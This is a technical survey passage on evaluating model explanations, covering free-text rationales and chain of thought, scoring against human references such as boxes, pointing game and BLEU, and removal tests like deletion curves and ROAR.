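A model that Rajani and colleagues trained to write rationales produced "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies". In a pipeline, the second model would receive that sentence and the three options, but not the question, which mentions a hike. The question can affect the answer only through the rationale, so researchers often call pipelines faithful by construction. The rationale cannot depend on the final answer, because the first model writes it before the second model answers.

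Rajani and colleagues actually gave the second model the question as well:

$$p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e).$$

The rationale can still influence the answer, but it no longer has to. The second model might predict "backpack" from the word "hike" without using the sentence about storing supplies.

The order can also be reversed, so that the system predicts first and explains afterwards:

$$p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y).$$

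In one version of their method, Rajani and colleagues gave a language model the question and options, followed by the answer and the word "because". The model generated "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". This is a post-hoc rationale, which can depend on the answer but cannot affect it.

Finally, a single model can produce both the answer and the rationale. T5 is a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. Narang and colleagues trained it to write the answer, then the word "explanation:" and then the rationale. For the hike question, the target output would be "backpack" followed by a sentence about backpacks. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the earlier ones. The formula is therefore the same as for predicting first and explaining afterwards, except that one set of learned numbers computes both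 factors. The rationale may draw on the same internal calculations as the answer, but nothing in the training requires it to.

A reader cannot recover the arrangement from the text. By the chain rule of probability,

$$p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y) = p(y, e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e),$$

so the same mixture of answers and rationales can come from either order. The two backpack sentences are a small example. Rajani and colleagues found that rationales written before and after the answer were often identical, or differed only in word order or in which option they mentioned. People who received only the rationale and the options guessed the model's answer 42% of the time in both cases.

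### Why pipelines fail on commonsense questions

Pipelines work well with highlights. One model selects a few words of a film review, and another classifies the review from those words alone. Camburu and colleagues had some success with the same design for written rationales on sentence pairs. Their pipeline chose the right label 81.6% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a model that predicted the label first. They graded 100 test examples themselves and judged about 50% of the pipeline's rationales correct, or 64% after they added an attention mechanism. The predict-first model's rationales were correct in 35% of the cases where it had the label right. Part of this gap arises because they picked the predict-first model for its label accuracy and the pipelines for their rationales.

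The e-SNLI templates also weaken the pipeline's guarantee. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on human-written rationales alone, and it predicted the correct label 96.8% of the time. A phrase such as "does not imply" suggests "neutral" whatever the sentences are about. The second model in a pipeline can therefore rely on the rationale's wording and ignore its content.

Pipelines perform poorly on commonsense questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared pipelines of two T5 models with a single T5 model that wrote the answer and then the rationale. On CoS-E v1.0, the pipeline answered 53.5% of questions correctly and the single model 64.8%, although the pipeline had twice as many parameters. On v1.11, the figures were 45.5% and 55.6%. On e-SNLI, the pipeline came within two points of the single model. A T5 model that gave no rationale was more accurate than both on all three datasets.

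One cause is that the second model never receives the question, and even a human-written rationale cannot fully replace it. For example, a reader cannot tell from the rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" whether the question was about people's aims or the taste of the food.

The other cause is that the pipeline's first model is never trained on the answer as a separate target, even though it must infer which option to support to write a useful rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the same answer-choosing model rationales from both systems. On CoS-E v1.0, that model scored 62.0% with rationales from the single model and 53.5% with those from the pipeline's first model, both far below its score with human-written rationales. On e-SNLI, the gap was only about one point. They suggest the gap is smaller there because e-SNLI has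 hundreds of thousands of training examples for just three labels, while the options in CoS-E change from question to question.

The comparison gives the single model an advantage, because that model has already written its answer and can repeat it in the rationale. For the hamburger question, it wrote "have fun" and then "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". That rationale makes the answer easy to guess, but this doesn't show that it helped produce the answer. Researchers who want good answers to commonsense questions therefore have to give up the pipeline's guarantee.

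### A correct rationale that played no part in the answer

A flaw in the sentence-pair data shows that an answer can have nothing to do with the rationale given for it. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a classifier can get 67% of the labels right from the second sentence alone. Some words predict the label; "sleeping", for instance, occurs mostly in contradictions.

Narang and colleagues used a pair of sentences in which someone is about to roll a bowling ball in the first and is napping on a couch in the second. A classifier that received only the second sentence could choose "contradiction" because of the word "napping". If a separate model then received both sentences and the label, it could write, as Narang and colleagues' model did, that a person cannot nap and get ready to bowl at the same time. This rationale would be fluent, true and a good argument for the label,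 but it would be wrong about the classifier, which had no information about bowling. Narang and colleagues' own model received both sentences and may have used them properly, but its rationale would have looked the same if it had not.

The formula $p(e \mid x, y)$ makes the problem general. It contains the answer but nothing about how the system reached it. If two classifiers give the same answer to the same question, a separate rationale writer will treat them identically, even if one of them always picks the last option. ("Backpack" was the last option.)

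An experiment by Camburu and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They trained one model to predict labels from the second sentence alone and another to write rationales from it. On the first 100 test examples, the first model got 66 labels right, but the second earned only about seven points for correct rationales. They conclude that a shortcut good enough for labels is much less useful for rationales. This result is reassuring if the rationale model has to rely on the same shortcut as the classifier. But the rationale model usually has the whole input in a system that predicts first and explains afterwards, so it can construct a better argument than the one the classifier used.

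An answer and its rationale may be more closely connected when one model produces both, and Wiegreffe and colleagues devised tests for such a connection. Narang and colleagues do not guarantee one, and write that their model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

### From trained explainers to prompted models

Narang and colleagues also found that a large model needs few human-written rationales. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on CoS-E with all the answers but only 100 rationales, and its rationales were about as good as those of a model trained on thousands. This is a weak test because the quality of CoS-E is low, but a similar experiment on e-SNLI also gave usable results. The model evidently learned to write plausible rationales mostly from its earlier training on web text.

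Newer language models can produce rationales without being trained on them. A user can ask for a rationale directly or put a few worked examples into the prompt. In the second method, called in-context learning, the model adapts to the examples while its learned parameters stay the same. Either people or a language model can write the rationales in these examples.

The order of answer and rationale still matters. If a model answers "backpack" and the user then asks why, the reply is a post-hoc rationale. If the model first writes that the man has to carry the food on foot and that a house stays where it is, and then answers "backpack", the text before the answer is a chain of thought. In this case, one model computes both factors of $p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, e)$. Each token of the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer, which a post-hoc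 rationale cannot do. But the input still includes the question, and the model might have answered "backpack" whatever it wrote first. Coming before the answer is therefore necessary for influencing it, but not sufficient.

Numbered steps don't show whether a text is a chain of thought or a post-hoc rationale. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, use a method called "post-hoc chain-of-thought", in which the model answers first and then writes a step-by-step explanation. This explanation is a post-hoc rationale, although it looks like a chain of thought.

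Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. Some products show users the reasoning itself, some show a summary of it, and others show only the answer. A summary is also generated text, and it can leave out or smooth over parts of the reasoning, even if the reasoning did determine the answer. If a user asks a model with hidden reasoning to explain its answer, the reply is again a post-hoc rationale.

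### Rationales as a way to raise accuracy

Language researchers often collect or generate rationales to help a model answer more questions correctly, not to reveal how it works. This was the main aim of Rajani and colleagues. On CoS-E v1.0, their answering model got 63.8% of questions right without rationales and 72.6% with generated ones. On the harder v1.11, generated rationales slightly lowered accuracy, from 56.7% to 55.7%. The rationales often contained the right answer, but the answering model didn't use it.

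A rationale can also raise accuracy just by giving away the answer. Sun and colleagues trained a T5 model with rationales for 5% of its training questions and tested it on CoS-E v1.11 questions with human-written rationales. It was right 89% of the time when the rationale gave away the answer without adding knowledge, and 55% of the time when the rationale did neither. Rationales that added knowledge without giving away the answer are the informative cases, and with these the model was right 60% of the time, compared with 41% for a model trained without rationales. Sun and colleagues report this as a 47% improvement, but it rests on only 59 questions. The comparison model is also a weak baseline, because adding the unfamiliar rationales lowered its accuracy over the whole test set from 57% to 46%.

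Dhaini and colleagues made a broader comparison with prompted models, testing GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B, all dated by 2026 standards, on six tasks. Each prompt contained six worked examples, chosen from questions the model had previously got wrong. The examples had either no rationales or rationales written by the same model, by an outside model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini) or, where the dataset included them, by humans. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and five runs.

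| Task | Examples only | With the model's own rationales | With human-written rationales | With GPT-4o-mini's rationales | Chain of thought, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 80.6 |
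| Causal judgement | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| School mathematics | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 80.9 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that rationales often help on the first five tasks, especially rationales from an outside model. The averages don't show how uneven the gains are, with the large ones in sarcasm and logic. Human-written rationales made little difference on the two datasets that had them. A model's own rationales did worse than no rationales on four of the six tasks. Chain of thought was best for mathematics, even though it was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its prompts contained no worked examples.

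Dhaini and colleagues also shuffled the rationales so that each example came with one for a different question from the same dataset. With human-written rationales, accuracy fell by about 11 points on e-SNLI but did not fall on ECQA. The models were therefore not getting an explanation of the particular question from the ECQA rationales. Selecting a model's own rationales for high scores on either of two automatic measures of faithfulness raised average accuracy by only about one point over choosing at random.

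Every example in this study was a question that the model had answered incorrectly. To produce the model's "own" rationale, Dhaini and colleagues gave it the correct answer and asked it to explain that answer, so the rationale did not explain the answer the model had originally given. They also tried the original rationales, in which the models justified their wrong answers, and these were less useful on average.

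## Scoring explanations against what people write or point at

Researchers in both fields often test an explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation, either a sentence someone wrote or a region someone marked. Once a person has supplied the reference, a program can use it to score any number of explanation methods. The score measures agreement with people, so it is informative about the model only if the model used the same evidence that people would use.

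### Boxes around objects

For image classifiers, the reference is usually a box around the labelled object. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the localisation task of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program has to name the main object in each picture and draw a box around it. To turn a heat map into a box, they kept the pixels with at least 15% of the map's highest value and drew a box around the largest connected patch. The usual rule counts a box $\hat{B}$ as correct if it overlaps enough with the box $B$ that a person drew:

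$$\frac{\text{area}(\hat{B} \cap B)}{\text{area}(\hat{B} \cup B)} \geq 0.5.$$

The localisation error is the percentage of pictures with a wrong label or a wrong box. With one guess per picture, the error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 57.20% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM had the lower error, at 45.14% compared with 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM's narrow lead with one guess comes from the classifier, not the heat maps. CAM needed a modified and retrained VGG-16, which mislabelled 33.40% of the pictures, compared with 30.38% for the original network used with Grad-CAM. With Grad-CAM, both the label and the box were right for 43.49% of pictures, which is 62% of those the network labelled correctly. For CAM, the equivalent share of correctly labelled pictures is 64%. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, criticise localisation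 error for mixing the ability to label an object with the ability to locate it. They recommend always drawing the map for the correct label, whatever the network predicted.

The cut-off for turning a map into a box also affects the score. Between 2016 and 2019, several papers reported large improvements over CAM, with accuracy on ImageNet rising from 43.6% to 48.7%. Some teams had tuned their settings on the test pictures. When Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of boxes for tuning and the best cut-off for its maps, none of the five newer methods improved much on CAM. A follow-up, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), also scored a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. The blob averaged 50.5 across three datasets, and on a dataset of bird photographs, methods with randomly chosen settings were likely to do worse than the blob. Photographers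 tend to put the object in the middle, so a map can score well without any information about the network.

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, proposed a test that needs no cut-off. A program draws a heat map for an object that is present in the picture and finds the map's highest point. If that point lies on the object, or within 15 pixels of it, the map scores a hit. The accuracy for each type of object is

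$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

and the final score is the average over all types. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset in which one large object often dominates. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, it scores only 27.7%.

Zhang and colleagues designed the pointing game to test their method, c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability). It passes a signal backwards from the class score through the network's positive connections. To explain "elephant" in a picture that also contains a zebra, it makes one map for "elephant" and another for "not elephant", then subtracts the second from the first. This removes much of the zebra, which appears in both maps. On one network, c-MWP scored 85.1% on PASCAL VOC and 53.8% on COCO.

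The pointing game only tests maps for objects that are present in the image, so Selvaraju and colleagues modified it to include absent objects. They drew maps for the network's five highest-scoring labels and let a method reject a label if its map's highest value was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent object counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The gap may come partly from better rejection rather than better pointing, since they observed that c-MWP highlights arbitrary regions when the object is absent.

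A method can locate objects accurately by pointing but draw poor boxes around them. Zhang and colleagues' contrastive step raised their pointing score on PASCAL VOC from 79.3% to 85.1%, but it also raised their box error on ImageNet from 38.7% to 57.0%. Subtracting the second map leaves only the most distinctive part of the object, such as an elephant's head. A point on the head counts as a hit, but a box around the head is too small. Neither score measures whether the classifier relied on the head or on the whole animal.

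### Where people look

A question about a photograph may concern the background or a small detail, so a box around the main object is a poor reference for scoring explanations. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected a better one in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They showed people a blurred photograph with a question and its correct answer, and people used the mouse to sharpen just enough of the photograph for someone else to answer the question. Other people then answered 78.7% of questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened regions contained nearly all the information needed.

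To compare a model's map with a person's, Das and colleagues shrink both to 14 × 14 cells, rank the 196 cells of each map by value and correlate the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if the maps are unrelated. Selvaraju and colleagues use the same procedure for Grad-CAM on 1,374 pairs of questions and images.

| Map compared with a person's map | Average rank correlation |
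|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| A prediction of where people look when there is no question | 0.497 |
| A fixed blob in the centre | 0.458 |
| Attention weights of the best question-answering model tested by Das and colleagues | 0.264 |
| Grad-CAM, on a different question-answering model | 0.136 |
| Random map | 0.000 |

Selvaraju and colleagues describe their model as surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions, because it was never trained on regions. The correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and human maps, 0.136, is above chance but far below that of a central blob that depends on neither the picture nor the question. Das and colleagues also repeated their comparison without the human maps that correlated positively with the central blob. The correlation then fell to −0.063 for the prediction of where people look and to 0.114 for the best question-answering model. Some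 of Grad-CAM's correlation may therefore also come from highlighting the center of the image.

### Counting shared words

Language researchers can compare a free-text rationale with a human-written one by counting the words they share. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, counts matching runs of words. If $p_n$ is the fraction of $n$-word runs in the generated sentence that also occur in the reference, then

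$$\text{BLEU-4} = b\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $b$ is a penalty for sentences shorter than the reference. CIDEr, which comes from image captioning, also compares runs of words but gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. A match on "surfboard" therefore counts for more than a match on "the".

*e-ViL* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for written explanations of answers about images, shows how scoring an explanation against a human-written reference can go wrong. For the question "Is the girl happy?" and the answer "yes", one good reason is "Because she has a big smile on her face". An equally good one is that the girl's team has scored, but a sentence with this reason may have no two-word sequence in common with the first. If the first is the reference, the other sentence then gets a BLEU-4 score of zero. "Because she has a big frown on her face" would score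 about 0.60, although it supports the opposite answer.

Researchers therefore also ask people whether a rationale supports the answer. Raters can accept different wordings, but they may also approve a sentence that has little to do with the picture. Marasović and colleagues tested this with a language model that received a question and its correct answer but no image. On questions about film scenes, raters who could see the image judged that 53% of the model's rationales supported the answer. When raters ignored the image, they accepted 71%. With raters who saw the image, the best model with access to visual information reached only 61%, and human-written rationales reached 87%. A model given the answer can evidently write many acceptable reasons without seeing the scene.

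### VQA-X: a sentence and a region for the same answer

Park and colleagues collected two datasets that allow both kinds of comparison. VQA-X contains 32,886 pairs of questions and answers about photographs. The researchers looked for questions that children under nine would struggle to answer, because the answer to a question like "What color is the banana?" is hard to explain when there is little to say beyond the colour. They also included pairs of similar pictures for which the same question has different answers. People saw the correct answer and wrote a sentence to justify it. In the validation and test sets, people also outlined the objects or regions that most clearly justified the answer, producing 6,000 visual annotations. ACT-X has the same kinds of annotation for 18,030 pictures of 397 activities, such as juggling and mowing a lawn.

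The regions people outlined for VQA-X avoid a problem with the maps made by having people sharpen parts of blurred photographs. Someone looking for a restaurant's name may sharpen several other buildings first, and those buildings then become part of the reference. The VQA-X annotators saw the whole picture clearly, so they could mark the evidence directly.

The Pointing and Justification model, which Park and colleagues built for these datasets, works as follows:

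1. An answering model takes the picture and question and predicts an answer. In the process, it computes an attention map, a 14 × 14 grid of weights over the picture.
2. An explanation model takes the picture, question and answer and computes a second attention map.
3. The explanation model averages the picture's features, weighted by the second map, and writes a sentence from the result, one word at a time.

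Park and colleagues trained the explanation model on human-written sentences but not on the outlined regions, so it learned where to point only because doing so improved its sentences. They compared it with a version that had no second map and with a version trained on ordinary picture descriptions, which can include different details from explanations. A description of police officers on motorcycles might mention that they are riding in formation, while an explanation of why they can arrest someone has to mention that they are police.

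In the table, "rated as good" is the percentage of sentences that at least two of three judges considered equal to or better than the human-written one.

| Version | VQA-X: BLEU-4 | VQA-X: CIDEr | VQA-X: rated as good | ACT-X: BLEU-4 | ACT-X: rated as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on descriptions | 6.1 | 36.2 | 34.5% | 6.9 | 22.9% |
| Trained on explanations, no second map | 18.0 | 66.3 | 40.1% | 16.9 | 21.4% |
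| Trained on explanations, with second map | 19.8 | 73.4 | 45.1% | 24.5 | 38.2% |

The second map improved the sentences on every measure. But on ACT-X, the version trained on descriptions scored less than half as high on BLEU-4 as the one without a map, and the judges still slightly preferred it. A model trained on explanations picks up their typical phrasing, which raises its BLEU score even if the reason it gives is poor.

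For these scores, the explanation model was given the correct answer, even when the answering model would have predicted a different one. The scores therefore measure how well the system can justify the correct answer. When the explanation model was given the predicted answer instead, BLEU-4 barely changed on VQA-X (19.5) but fell to 15.3 on ACT-X.

On VQA-X, the explanation model's attention map had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the regions people outlined, compared with 0.22 for the answering model's map. On ACT-X, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.01. Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write explanations improves pointing, which is true if good pointing means agreement with people. But the system used only the answering model's map to choose the answer, so that map is more direct evidence of how the system reached it, despite its lower score.

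### What automatic scores miss

*e-ViL* compared four models, including the one by Park and colleagues, on VQA-X and two other datasets. Crowd workers first answered each question themselves, which made them think about the picture and let the researchers discard careless raters. They then judged whether an explanation justified the answer. A "yes" counted as 1, a "weak yes" as 2/3, a "weak no" as 1/3 and a "no" as 0. Each score is an average over 300 examples the model answered correctly, with three raters per example.

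On this scale, converted to percentages, the Pointing and Justification model scored 65.4 on VQA-X and the best model scored 71.5. Even the human-written reference explanations scored only 84.5. The model by Marasović and colleagues was given only a list of object names as information about the picture, yet it averaged 62.8 over the three datasets, compared with 59.2 for the Pointing and Justification model. *e-ViL* attributes this to the language model's ability to write convincing explanations.

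*e-ViL* also correlated the ratings of 3,566 generated explanations with ten automatic scores. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, had the highest rank correlation, at 0.293, while BLEU-4 reached 0.216. The correlations varied widely between datasets. On VQA-X, BLEU-4 reached 0.373 and CIDEr 0.404. On Visual Commonsense Reasoning, the dataset of film scenes from *From Recognition to Cognition*, neither had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. Many different reasons can be valid for what a film character will do next, whereas many VQA-X explanations are predictable. Someone who knows that the answer is "surfing" can guess "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" without seeing the picture. A high BLEU score is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation on VQA-X, and almost no evidence on the film scenes.

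### When the model used the wrong evidence

If a model used the wrong evidence, a faithful explanation should differ from the human reference, and all these tests would mark it down for that. Better scores for sentence similarity or more careful outlines would not fix this problem.

Suppose a heat map scores each patch of a picture by the probability that a picture containing such a patch shows a duck. The score might be 0.95 for a duck's head, 0.6 for water and 0.4 for a duck's feet, because the feet are usually under the water. Any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues proved that, with scores like these, a cut-off can separate an object from the background only if every part of the object is at least as strong a clue to the label as every part of the background. They conclude that image labels alone are not enough to locate objects. The result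 also means that a map meant to explain a classifier can be exactly right about the evidence and still fail a test that compares it with the object's location.

In Zhang and colleagues' pictures, the map for "sink" highlighted the tap, which they attribute to taps and sinks often appearing together. The pointing game counts this as a miss, but the classifier had probably learned to recognise sinks by their taps, in which case the map was right. The reverse error is also possible. Grad-CAM still highlighted the cat after added noise had reduced the probability of "tiger cat" to almost nothing, and the pointing game would count this as a hit.

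Free-text rationales have the same problem. A faithful rationale for the classifier that relied on the word "napping" would mention only that word. It would get a low BLEU score against a human-written reference about napping and bowling, and human raters would probably reject it too. The *e-ViL* benchmark builds this problem into its overall score by giving zero to every explanation of a wrong answer, even one that reveals exactly why the model went wrong.

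A low score can therefore mean either that the model used poor evidence or that the explanation misreported good evidence. Sometimes disagreement with human annotations is useful because it reveals a bias in the model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine, but its accuracy on a more balanced set of pictures was only 82%. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men while 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. If someone had outlined the uniforms as the proper evidence, the maps that exposed this bias would have scored badly. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the maps were right than any overlap with an outline would have been.

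### Agreement as a goal in itself

These objections apply when an explanation is supposed to describe the model. They are weaker against a justification, which is what Park and colleagues set out to produce. A justification only has to show why the answer fits the evidence, and people are reasonable judges of that. Human ratings suit this purpose better than BLEU because a rater can accept a good reason that nobody wrote down in advance.

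Even for justifications, the quality of the reference matters. Tan divides the human explanations in language datasets into three types. Some describe part of the mechanism that leads from the input to the label. For example, "it" refers to the album and "on July 1, 1997" is its release date, so the album came out in 1997. Others only point to evidence, such as the two sentences that contain these facts. Tan argues that evidence alone is not an explanation, because it leaves out how to get from the evidence to the label. The third type gives a procedure, such as checking whether the words "and his wife" appear between two names. The outlined regions in VQA-X are evidence, so even a perfect match with them would leave out the reasoning. The sentences in VQA-X can also describe a mechanism.

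The reference also depends on what the researchers ask. "Why does this input have this label?" is too vague for most people to answer, so researchers ask a narrower question. For film reviews, one team asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and another asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. A short highlight could match the first team's reference but not the second's. Annotators have nothing to mark when the label describes an absence, as with a comment that contains no personal attack or a sky without clouds.

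Tan also observes that even when people can explain a judgement, they leave out most of the steps. Some labels, such as the popularity of a message or the effect of a medical treatment, do not come from human judgement. A model may find patterns in such data that people do not recognise, and scoring it against human-written explanations could then penalise it for using them. Tan still considers incomplete explanations useful, provided researchers study what is missing and do not treat every explanation as ground truth.

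### Rewarding a model for agreement

Agreement with people can also be a training target. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, to reason from the regions that people had marked. The models write a chain of thought before they answer.

Their saliency map estimates how much each image patch contributed to the answer by way of the chain of thought. The program multiplies the attention weights between the image and the reasoning text by those between the reasoning text and the answer. It uses the result to estimate each patch's contribution to the scores of the answer's words, and then sets negative values to zero. If $s_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$, the reward for agreement is the share that falls inside the human-drawn box:

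$$R_{\text{saliency}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} s_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} s_i}.$$

The model also gets one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. For each of about 8,000 training questions, the program samples eight responses and adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the pointing game rose from 24.49% to 38.63%. The saliency reward accounts for less than half of this gain, because the same kind of training without it reached 32.58%. In a small study, 12 volunteers gave ten of the trained model's maps an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the original model. Both scores measure agreement with people. A higher pointing game score was to be expected, because the game used the same kind of boxes and maps as the reward.

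Gong and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it draws on the relevant part of the image. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness differently. If a model answers from the background and its map shows the background, the map is faithful by their definition, but the model gets a low reward in Gong and colleagues' training. Such training aims to change the evidence the model uses. If it succeeds, human references become a fairer test, because the model then relies on what people would point at.

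The map alone cannot show whether the training succeeded. It tracks only direct contributions from image patches, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that methods that need more compute may be more faithful. The reward could therefore shift these direct contributions into the box while information from the rest of the picture still reached the answer indirectly. Gong and colleagues tested their maps by deleting and inserting pixels, but they did so on the original 3-billion-parameter model. Maps that are faithful before training can become less so once the model is rewarded for how they look.

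A test that does not use the map gives better evidence. Gong and colleagues added noise either inside or outside the boxes and measured how many questions the model still answered correctly. Noise inside the boxes hurt the trained model more than the original, which suggests that it had come to depend more on those regions. Their figures do not show that it depended less on the background. They state that noise outside the boxes hurt the trained model less than the original, but the trained model started from a higher accuracy (74.4% against 70.8%) and lost at least as many points as the original in all four noise conditions.

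The saliency reward also raised Saliency-R1's accuracy by an average of 1.5% across nine benchmarks. Better focus on the relevant parts of the image may not explain this gain. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested that explanation on two earlier methods, which trained question-answering models to be more sensitive to regions that people considered relevant. On a dataset where the common answers differ between training and test questions, the methods raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. Using irrelevant regions instead gave 48.0% and 49.2%, and random regions worked equally well. The extra training objective had apparently helped by making the models less likely to guess the most common answer. Even with the relevant regions, at most 30% of correct answers depended most on a region that people ranked among the top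 three.

That dataset was unusual because models scored higher on it by forgetting common answers, and the same methods lowered accuracy on an ordinary dataset. Saliency-R1's gains on ordinary benchmarks may therefore have a different cause. Training another copy of the model with rewards for randomly placed boxes would test this. Gong and colleagues varied the parts of the reward and the method of drawing the map, but they always used the human-drawn boxes.

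## Testing heat maps and highlighted words by removing evidence and randomising models

If a classifier relied on a cat's striped side, covering that side should make it less confident that the picture shows a tiger cat. A removal test deletes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and measures how the output changes, so it doesn't need a human explanation for comparison.

### Deletion and insertion curves

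Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a deletion test and an insertion test. The deletion test has four steps:

1. The program ranks the pixels by their value in the saliency map.
2. It replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour, runs the classifier again and records the probability of the original label.
3. It repeats this with more and more pixels until nothing of the picture is left.
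4. It plots the probability against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and the program removes a quarter of the picture at a time. With one map, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the area is about 0.21. With another, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the area is about 0.54. The first map was better at finding the pixels the classifier needed.

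The insertion test starts without the picture's details and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. In this test, a large area under the probability curve is good, because the probability should rise early. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred picture, since the model might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion, they prefer a constant colour to blur, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

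The two tests favour different kinds of map. Deletion begins with the real picture, so a sharp map that picks out the decisive pixels does well. Insertion begins with almost nothing, so a more spread-out map can help by restoring useful context. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) uses this difference to explain why its own method did best on deletion while RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, did well on insertion. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found a similar split for models that label every pixel of a picture. Maps made by masking regions scored best on deletion, while maps from a method related to Grad-CAM scored best on insertion.

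Selvaraju and colleagues had already done a simpler check of Grad-CAM, measuring the rank correlation between occlusion maps and each method's maps, averaged over 2,510 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. The ranking supports this conclusion, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and occlusion maps are an imperfect standard.

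### Retraining after removal

Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to occlusion also applies to deletion. The probability of "tiger cat" may fall because the damaged picture looks strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour reduced the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the labels was still there, but the original network could not use it.

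ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test by Hooker and colleagues, trains a new network after each removal. It draws a map for every picture in the training and test sets, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the maps are good, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs at the top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but stayed level with retraining until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

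On photographs, the popular methods of plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the picture without using the network. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than random. Both add noise to the picture 15 times and compute a map each time. VarGrad takes the variance of these maps, and SmoothGrad-Squared takes the average of their squares. SmoothGrad, which takes the ordinary average of the maps, was no better than random.

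Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) did, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods, slightly ahead of the paper's own method. The paper suggests that smooth maps have an advantage in ROAR. When its own maps were smoothed, they did about as well as Grad-CAM's.

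Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may learn from evidence that the original one ignored. Suppose a cat's ears and tail are equally good clues, and the original classifier used only the ears. A correct map highlights the ears, so the test removes them, and the new network learns to use the tail. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all such duplicate evidence is gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can also be a clue. For example, the new network can learn to recognise a cat from a cat-shaped hole in the image.

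### Filling the gaps, and the advantage of blurry maps

ROAD (Remove and Debias) tries to avoid retraining by making the damaged picture look more natural. It fills each missing pixel with a value estimated from its neighbours, plus a little noise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced ROAD, compared the rankings of eight methods with and without retraining, using this filling both times. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Retraining therefore changes the rankings little when the filling is good, but this agreement doesn't show that either version of the test measures faithfulness.

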